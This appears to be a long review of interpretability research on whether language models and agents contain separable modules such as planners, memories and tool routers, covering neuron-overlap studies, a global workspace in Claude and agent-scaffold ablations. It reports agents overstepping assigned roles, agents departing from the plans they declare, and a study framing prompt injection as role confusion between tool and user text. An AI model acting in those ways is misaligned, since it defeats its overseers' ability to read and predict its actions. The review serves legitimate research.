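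How distinct the domains look depends heavily on how many parts a study counts. When Han and colleagues took the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within a domain was 5.4 times overlap across domains. The ratio fell to 2.1 for the top 1% and 1.4 for the top 5%, where overlap was 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains. Hanna's language tasks have almost the same ratio (15 to 11, or about 1.4). Percentages of neurons and of connections aren't directly comparable, but the similarity suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how many of the top-ranked parts each team included. The neurons with the strongest effects differ by domain, but the larger sets of parts that a task requires are much less distinct.

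Five of Han's eight language tasks test agreement, three of them between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these". Both tasks test agreement in 10 of the 28 pairs of language tasks, which probably raises the average overlap. This can't explain why Han's language tasks shared so little with the other tasks, so the choice of language tasks is at most a small part of the answer.

Size made no consistent difference among Han's six models. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 in the smallest model, 5.9 in one with 32 billion parameters and 4.3 in the largest. Hanna's models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, are between GPT-2 and Han's models in size, so they could still be less divided than Han's. But they could do most of Hanna's tasks well, so the usual explanation for GPT-2's result doesn't apply to them. Running Han's analysis on Hanna's models would separate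 the effect of size from that of the method.

The two studies agree more closely when they intervene in the network. Han's ablations and Hanna's cross-task tests both separate language from other abilities. This is decent evidence that some processes are specific to language, but not that a single circuit handles all of it.

### Mixed results from a method borrowed from brain scanning

In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked for language neurons the way neuroscientists look for language regions. They compared neurons' activations on ordinary sentences and on lists of made-up words, and selected the neurons that differed most. According to Han and colleagues, these neurons played a causal role in language tasks, but the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

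Hanna and colleagues doubt even the language result. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so they are likely to show large differences between any two kinds of text. Setting these neurons to zero can ruin a model's performance on every task. Attribution patching is less affected by this problem, because a neuron whose activation is huge but the same on both prompts gets a score of zero.

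The mixed results for reasoning are also only weak evidence against Han's finding, because the neurons that respond most strongly to a kind of text aren't necessarily the ones that affect the answer.

### Groups by subject area

Han and Hanna both chose their categories in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm find the groups. They recorded how active each neuron was on a varied collection of texts in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm then sorted neurons and texts into matching groups so as to maximise

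$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times B,$$

where $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own group and $B$ is higher when the groups are similar in size. It moved one neuron or text at a time to whichever group gave the highest score, and stopped when no move helped.

The groups corresponded to subject areas, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With more groups, the areas became narrower. For example, a single writing group in the 3-billion-parameter model split into creative, formal and professional writing when the researchers used 20 groups instead of ten.

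The method can't show that the groups are separate, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one group. It would return ten groups even from a thoroughly mixed network if the researchers asked for ten. The groups' activity predicted the category of new texts, which is better evidence that they mean something. In the largest model, with 15 groups, the predictions were 82% accurate, but an ordinary clustering method reached 79%. Without ablations, the groups meet only the readable grade.

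One group, concentrated in the lower layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, was named "information retrieval." That sounds like a module label, but the group names came from language models' summaries of the texts that activated each group most. The group could therefore respond to requests to look something up without doing the retrieval itself.

### Where planner, memory and tool router would fit

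None of these maps contains a planner or a tool router, but they could still exist. An analysis can group only the tasks it includes, and none of Han's 46 tasks requires the model to plan a series of actions, choose a tool or manage a store of memories.

The maps suggest that a network may instead reuse the same parts for different jobs. Checking a fare against the 900-euro limit may use the same arithmetic neurons whether a diagram assigns the check to the planner or the tool router. Working out what the traveller would prefer may use social reasoning neurons that also help to answer questions about a novel. The planner would then be a way of using many parts together rather than a separate part, similar to Michael Anderson's account of how brain regions are reused.

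To test whether the network divides by function, researchers could vary the operation and the subject of the tasks independently. The table uses invented overlaps to show what two kinds of network would produce.

| Pair of tasks | Network divided by operation | Network divided by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip and plan a software project | 12% | 3% |
| Plan a trip and recall a detail of a trip | 3% | 12% |
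| Plan a trip and recall a detail of a software project | 3% | 3% |

A real network could show both patterns, with more overlap in each of the first two rows than in the third. All the prompts should have the same format, and ablations should follow.

Three tasks in Hanna and colleagues' data form a group that resembles a kind of memory: identifying who received an object, naming an object's colour and saying what was in a box. Their overlap averaged 0.27, far above the usual 0.11. Hanna and colleagues suggest that all three involve keeping track of a situation, but all three also require the model to find an item earlier in the prompt and copy it. Another task, repeating the last of four random tokens, overlapped slightly more with these three than with most others, which favours copying as the explanation. Naming the capital of a country and naming the country of a capital formed a separate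 pair, with an overlap of 0.43.

This fits the earlier evidence that a model handles facts in the prompt differently from facts in its weights. But this is only a hint, because the three-task group became much less distinct when the researchers tested the circuits on each other's tasks.

### A shared workspace in Claude

Separate parts have to exchange information. Global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain, holds that many specialised processes work in parallel and share results through a small common space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models contain something similar.

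The team looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated the average effect of a small change in the stream $h$ at position $t$ on the final layer at that position and every later one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

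Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into word scores gives one direction for each word. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these directions.

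Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether different processes use the same contents. The team asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, then replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer.

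According to Anthropic, the J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. But in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space directions as ordinary directions.

When the researchers removed the workspace's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether texts were positive or negative, and found facts in passages about as well as before. Its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller intact model. The tasks that suffered may depend on the workspace, or they may just be harder and so easier to disrupt.

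A different experiment avoids much of this problem by using one Spanish passage and one edit. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The process that continues the text evidently gets the language from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the Spanish words in the prompt.

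So one model can have both a common medium and processes that bypass it. Among agent components, the J-space most closely matches the working memory in CoALA, since it holds intermediate results that other processes use. The match isn't one-to-one, because at the start of a line of verse the J-space also contains the planned rhyme, and replacing that word changes the whole line. A researcher who ablated the J-space could therefore report a planner after seeing planning fail, or a memory after testing multi-step recall.

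A workspace like this also makes double dissociations harder to find. If planning and tool choice both depend on it, any ablation that disturbs it will harm both, even if the rest of each process is separate. Simon made an allowance for consumption, which links most parts of an economy, and a similar allowance would be useful here. Researchers could hold the contents of the workspace fixed while they ablate a supposed planner, then see whether tool choice still works.

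Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with the brain. They find no obviously separable input processors in the model, and information moves through the layers without looping back. The workspace also operates only in some layers, and the method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Some models may not share one representation across uses. Steele and colleagues could change the colour that a Qwen model reported without changing the colour it seemed to reason with.

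Anthropic studied its own models, so outside checks matter. It has published code and a demonstration on open models. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during the research, and say that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Such criticism is useful, but independent replication would be stronger evidence.

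### Modules that engineers build in

Engineers can also divide a network before training it. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller networks called experts take the place of one MLP layer. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token's vector $x$ to the few with the highest scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it. With eight experts of equal size and $k = 2$, each token uses a quarter of the expert parameters. Han and colleagues note that developers adopted this design largely because it reduces the number of parameters in use.

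This router selects part of the network for one token in one layer, while a tool router selects an outside service for the agent. The flight-search call alone may consist of dozens of tokens, each of which passes through many of the network's routers. The word "expert" refers to a place in the architecture, and nothing in the formula makes one expert plan and another remember.

Developers can encourage experts to specialise. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., ICLR 2026) gives them a brain-like division of labour. Han and colleagues report that this preserved the model's reasoning performance and made it easier to interpret and steer. An engineer could try training separate experts for planning, memory and tool choice, and would then at least know where to look for each.

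But Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman found that structurally separate modules in an artificial network don't always take on separate functions. Two modules can each learn some of both jobs if each has enough capacity and receives the information it needs. Even in an agent with a separate planning model, such as AI-SearchPlanner, the large model that answers the question may still do some planning.

Built-in modules therefore need the same tests as any other candidate. If one expert handles 60% of the tokens when a model plans a trip and 55% when it recalls a detail, that expert probably handles a large share of tokens whatever the task. Even a large difference would only show that the router responds to the kind of text. To show that the expert is a planner, a researcher would have to disable it, let the router choose among the others, and find that planning gets worse while recall and tool choice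 stay nearly unchanged.

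## Testing a whole agent across many model calls

The travel agent may call its model dozens of times before it books anything. It uses one call to write the plan, others to choose tools, and another to check the fare against the budget. Most of the tests described so far look inside a single call. Engineers usually test the parts of a whole agent more simply, by taking out a part such as the planner, running the agent again and measuring how far its performance falls. The size of the fall shows how useful the part is, but it is weak evidence about the network, because removing part of the scaffold leaves every weight in place.

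### Taking a part out of the scaffold

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) is a good case for examining this kind of test because its designers based its parts on neuroscience. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (Webb, Mondal and Momennejad, 2025) starts from the observation that planning in the human brain relies on several processes, each associated mainly with particular regions. In MAP, language-model modules that imitate such processes interact to produce a plan. The table shows what each process could involve in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

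| Process | In the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|
| Conflict monitoring | Check whether a proposed move breaks a rule |
| State prediction | Work out where the discs will be after the move |
| State evaluation | Judge how close that position is to the goal |
| Task decomposition | Set an intermediate goal, such as freeing the largest disc |
| Task coordination | Decide when to move on to the next intermediate goal |

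Webb and colleagues tested MAP on this puzzle, on finding routes through a graph, on PlanBench (a benchmark of planning problems) and on StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning questions). MAP did significantly better than standard prompting methods and other agents. It also worked with smaller, cheaper models and transferred better between tasks.

They also report that language models can often carry out these functions in isolation but struggle to coordinate them towards a goal. So a model can often check a move when prompted, and removing the monitoring module only removes that prompt. This differs from brain damage, which destroys tissue that performed the function.

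A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect of such a removal can be. Three discs take at least seven moves. If the model proposes an illegal move 10% of the time, it gets through seven moves without one in $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of games. Now add a monitor that catches 80% of illegal moves, never rejects a legal one, and asks for a new proposal after each rejection. The share of games without an illegal move rises to

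$$\left(1 - \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.1 \times 0.8}\right)^7 \approx 86\%,$$

where the fraction is the chance that an accepted move is illegal. Removing the monitor therefore costs 38 percentage points. Nothing in the calculation depends on which heads and neurons do the checking, so the drop would be just as large if the proposing call and the checking call used exactly the same ones.

Removing two modules in turn could produce a double dissociation. The agent might make illegal moves in a sensible order without monitoring, and legal moves that don't bring it closer to the goal without decomposition. The two would be separate modules by Sternberg's criterion, but that separation is in the scaffold, where it can be found by reading the code. It could also be a mistake to conclude that no monitoring happens if performance stays the same without the monitor, because the model may be checking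 its moves, without being asked, in the call that proposes them.

MAP's success is evidence that dividing work among prompts in a way drawn from neuroscience is useful. A researcher could test whether this division is better than others by comparing MAP with an agent that makes the same number of calls of similar length but divides the work differently. Even if MAP did clearly better, that wouldn't show that the network has five matching processes.

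*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) illustrates that a scaffold's components can change while the network stays the same. It is a small comparison of three designs, all using only GPT-4o, with 15 tasks per configuration and 6 to 25 distractors.

| | One agent | Planner and executor with shared memory | Separate planner, executor and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
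| Time with 6 distractors | 71 s | 108 s | 189 s |
| Time with 25 distractors | 231 s | 244 s | 260 s |

The single agent had no separate planner, but it completed the same tasks. With few distractors, it scored slightly higher than the fully divided agent for planning (4.77 against 4.63 out of 10) and clearly higher for filling in the tools' parameters (8.08 against 7.12). Sompalle recommends separate roles when there are many distractors, because the divided agent slowed down by a factor of only 1.38, against 3.24 for the single agent. But the single agent was still the fastest with 25 distractors. An agent with a perfect score on 15 tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 18%, so the designs may differ in reliability more than the table shows.

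### The same weights as planner and executor

A planner prompt and an executor prompt will produce different activations because their text differs. It is harder to tell whether the role itself changes the computation, beyond the effect of the words that assign it.

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for agents' roles in the model's activations. They studied ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems that simulate a software company. The same model plays the chief executive, the programmer and the code reviewer, with a different instruction for each. These agents often do each other's jobs. For example, a reviewer told only to comment may rewrite the program. When ChatDev ran on Qwen2.5-7B, at least one agent overstepped its role in 42.7% of tasks.

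For each role $r$, the researchers ran the model on $N$ tasks with and without the role's instruction, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token:

$$v_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_n^{r} - h_n^{\emptyset}\right)$$

The instruction shifted the activations clearly and consistently. The team also trained a probe to estimate the probability $p$ that an agent was overstepping its role. They added $\alpha p\,v_r$ to the stream at every token the agent wrote, which pushed the agent towards its role most strongly when $p$ was highest. This lowered the share of tasks with an overstepping agent from 42.7% to 7.8%. Adding the vector at constant strength lowered it further, to 5.9%, but sometimes produced meaningless text.

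The vector clearly affects behaviour. It may still represent something other than the role, because the instruction is the same text in every pair. Suppose that this text changes the activations by $\rho$ because of the role it assigns, and by $w$ because of its particular words, its length and its place in the prompt. For task $n$,

$$h_n^{r} - h_n^{\emptyset} = \rho + w + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ varies from task to task. Averaging over many tasks removes $\varepsilon_n$, but $w$ is the same every time, so the average approaches $\rho + w$ however many tasks the researchers use. In Yang and colleagues' notation, the instruction also comes after the task. If the prompts really end that way, each pair compares the end of an instruction with the end of a task description, and almost any added paragraph would produce two separate clusters.

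The probe has a similar weakness. A reviewer that rewrites the program tends to end its output with code, while one that only comments ends with prose, so the probe may partly be detecting code. In one example, the probe's estimate began to rise before the reviewer had written anything outside its role. That suggests some anticipation, but it is a single example.

Paraphrases would help separate the role from the wording. If a researcher writes the planner's instruction in 20 ways that share few words, the values of $w$ differ and partly cancel out. A vector calculated from ten versions should then work for the other ten, but it should fail to enforce a different role. Yang and colleagues' main experiments instead compare their method with other ways of keeping agents in role, such as fine-tuning and examples in the prompt.

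### Tags, style and position

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) controlled for wording more directly. Chat models use tags to mark the source of each stretch of text: system instructions, the user, the model's own reasoning, its reply or a tool. The researchers took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in each of the five tags in turn. Because the words were identical, a probe trained to tell the five versions apart could learn only how the tags affect the activations.

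They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening and measured the average probability it assigned to the model's reasoning being reasoning. This was 85% with the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% when the whole conversation had user tags. In four models, text in the style of a user still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when it was tagged as tool output.

The probe therefore responds mostly to style, although it learned only from tags. The model seems to represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in nearly the same way. The probe's score for system instructions also fell steadily the later a token came in the text, and inserting new system tags had no effect.

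A probe that distinguishes planner calls from executor calls may be detecting the style of the text, since a plan usually looks like a numbered list and an executor's output usually looks like a tool call. It may also be detecting the text's position in a prompt that grows with every step. These possibilities make it harder to tell whether the network has separate processes for planning and execution.

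A better test would put the same question in both prompts, such as which booking comes next, and require a one-word answer. The researcher would find the components that matter most in each call, then ablate each set in both calls. If ablating each set harmed only the call it came from (a double dissociation), that would be good evidence that the roles engage different processes. If ablating either set harmed both calls, the role may change little apart from the input. The circuits that Mao and colleagues found behind three memory prompts shared some features, so a mixed result is quite likely.

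### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

A plan passes from one call to the next as text, so researchers can check whether an agent follows it without looking inside the network. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, did this in September 2026. They gave each model the same tasks and the same possible actions under three conditions:

1. No plan. The model chooses one action at a time in a ReAct loop.
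2. Plan in the prompt. The model chooses a type of plan and writes the plan. The same loop then receives the plan as text, but nothing makes the agent follow it.
3. Routing. The model chooses a type of plan, and scaffold code passes the task to a program written for that type, which controls the order of the later calls.

There were four types of plan. A predefined plan stays fixed, and a sequential plan changes after each step if necessary. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. In a search, the agent writes several plans and carries out each one, and a judge picks the best result.

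Oota and colleagues tested agents on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena). They used a rule-based checker to test whether the agents in the second condition carried out every step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The table shows how often they did.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
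|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If DeepSeek-V4 had the same chance of keeping each step whatever the plan's length, its 37% on the shorter plans would imply about 23% on plans of six or seven steps, close to its actual 21%. The same calculation gives 23% for Qwen3.6 and 36% for Gemma 4, but their actual rates were only 10% and 5%. These two models seem more likely to miss each step when the plan is longer.

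The checker is imprecise. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human judges was $\kappa$ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. So people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, and the percentages depend on how strictly a researcher defines "followed".

The success rates don't depend on the checker. The last column shows the result when the agent used for every task the one type of plan that worked best overall.

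| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Routing | Best single type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
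| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |

Putting the plan in the prompt changed the success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points across all four benchmarks. Routing helped much more on these two benchmarks. But DeepSeek-V4's jump from 48.0% to 91.8% comes from using search on every task, which gives the agent about three attempts. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge. Search still beat it by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, so extra attempts explain only part of search's advantage.

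The models were poor at choosing a type of plan. Oota and colleagues compared the models' choices with shuffled ones, which kept each model's overall preferences but ignored the task, and the real choices worked no better. The evidence suggests that this step, which a diagram of the routed agent could label "plan selector", reflects a general preference for certain types of plan and doesn't match plans to tasks.

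### Reading plans and beliefs from text stores

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that people can read an agent's plans and beliefs from its labelled text stores. For example, if a store labelled "plan" lists steps in English, an overseer could read it to see what the agent is going to do.

The results from Oota and colleagues' second condition count against this as a general claim. In ten of the twelve combinations of benchmark and model, the agent departed from its declared plan more often than it followed the plan. An overseer who relied on the plan to predict the order of the agent's actions would usually have been wrong.

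A defender could reply that people also depart from plans they did have. An agent that finds a cupboard empty should change course. But an overseer who reads the store needs the new plan, and this condition didn't require the agent to write one down. Adding the plan also hardly changed the success rate. The plan may have done little to guide the agent, or it may only have described what the agent would have done anyway.

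The argument is stronger for the routed agents, because code reads the plan and starts the steps in order, so the stored text controls what happens next. The agents may still not finish the plan. On ALFWorld, they completed every part of a hierarchical plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks before they ran out of steps. An overseer should therefore check whether any code enforces the stored text before trusting it.

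Stored beliefs raise the same problem. The budget recorded in a memory file may differ from the one the model uses to compare fares, and Steele and colleagues' colour experiments suggest that this kind of mismatch can happen even within a single prompt. A memory entry is good evidence of what the agent believes only if changing the entry changes what the agent does.

### A web agent that invents buttons

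The reasons for an agent's actions may be hard to read even when the actions themselves are easy to read. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the usual single-pass methods to an agent on live websites. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B received the task, a summary of the page, a list of available actions and up to three earlier steps. It wrote one sentence of thought and then was supposed to choose an action from the list. In 300 runs it took 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were hallucinated, meaning they weren't on the list.

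In many of these mistakes, the agent seems to use a strategy that doesn't suit the page. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there, when it could have clicked "Shop".

The researchers tried to locate the cause by strengthening attention heads and weakening MLP layers. They also trained a probe to detect hallucinated actions and steered the residual stream along the probe's direction.

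| Intervention | Hallucinated actions corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple all heads in layer 22 and halve the MLPs in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Triple the ten heads with the largest individual effects and halve the MLPs in layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Steer along the probe's direction in layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering, with the list of actions in a new format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

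The first row shows the best of dozens of combinations of heads and layers. There are about twice as many valid actions as hallucinated ones, so even a low rate of breaking valid actions matters. At these rates, the intervention would lower the share of hallucinated actions from 32.6% to only about 31.3%, while the steering would lower it to about 9.5%. A single direction therefore controls much of the behaviour, although the search found no small set of components that does. The same was true of the decision to call a tool.

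Steering worked best just before the model wrote which part of the page to use. By then the model had already written its thought and the type of action, so the probe may partly be picking up on that text. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80, but steering at that point corrected at most 41.5% of them and broke 10.8% of valid actions. Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably small, with about 41 hallucinated actions in the original format and 31 in the new one. Even so, steering probably does work less well when a structured list is changed to a numbered one, which would mean that the steering direction depends partly on the format.

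### Why single-pass methods strain over long runs

Aghzal and colleagues deleted the valid action the agent had chosen and ran the agent again to create minimal pairs for activation patching. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. At the following step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half their words. Copying activations between the runs after that would mix the effect of one decision with the effects of being on different pages.

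An agent can also draw the information for a choice from different places. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions with random noise, some of the agent's choices changed. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier and could recover its choice from the record of its own past actions. Averaging over all steps could therefore make the list look moderately important, when it can be essential in some steps and unnecessary in others.

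Restoring the original activations after corrupting the list was less informative. Recovery was greatest in the last of the model's 28 layers, but restoring the stream there should bring back much of the original answer wherever the decision took place.

Features learned from ordinary text didn't help much either. The team got them from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features much as a transcoder breaks down an MLP layer's computation. The features that differed most between valid and hallucinated actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the mistake. Training the autoencoder on agents' own runs might produce better features.

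An earlier version of the study, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, describes two more problems that affect any long run. A mistake can stay hidden for several steps. The travel agent might buy a non-refundable flight at step 3 and discover at step 9 that it can't afford a hotel, so a researcher who examines only step 9 would miss the mistake. The environment can also change by itself. If the last cheap room sells out between two runs, identical computations inside the model lead to different outcomes.

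All this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of failure, so other agents may be easier to analyse. Matching runs would still be hard, because every action changes the agent's next input.

### A practical order for the tests

For an agent that makes many model calls, it makes sense to test the scaffold first, which takes less work, and to examine the network's internals only after those tests have turned up a call worth studying.

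1. Save enough to restart the agent from any call: the full prompt, the output, the contents of every store and the state of the environment. Use a recorded or simulated environment, because live websites and prices change.

2. Remove one part of the scaffold at a time. As controls, replace the part with a neutral call of similar length, and separately give the agent extra attempts. If either control recovers the lost performance, the part's label probably doesn't explain its benefit.

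3. Edit the stores and restart from the next call. In the travel agent, swap the flight and hotel steps in the stored plan, or change the budget from 900 to 600 euros. Edit an irrelevant detail as a control. If the agent ignores the change, look for another copy of the old information, such as the record of its earlier actions, and edit that as well.

4. Choose a call in which an edit changed the next action. The prompts before and after the edit share the same page, task and history, so they form the minimal pair that patching needs. It helps to choose an edit that keeps the number of tokens the same. Probes, patching and ablation can now be used as in any single call.

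5. Repeat the search with paraphrased role instructions and a different format for the list of tools. Discard components that matter only with the original wording.

6. Ablate the supposed planner's components in planner calls, executor calls and memory calls, and on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. Do the same with the components found for the other labels. Compare the results with ablations of other components that do as much damage overall.

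7. Apply the ablations in complete runs, restarting many times from the same saved point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 50%, a researcher needs about 385 runs for each condition. If that is too expensive, the first action after the restart is a cheaper measure, and at that point the altered and unaltered runs still share the same page and history.
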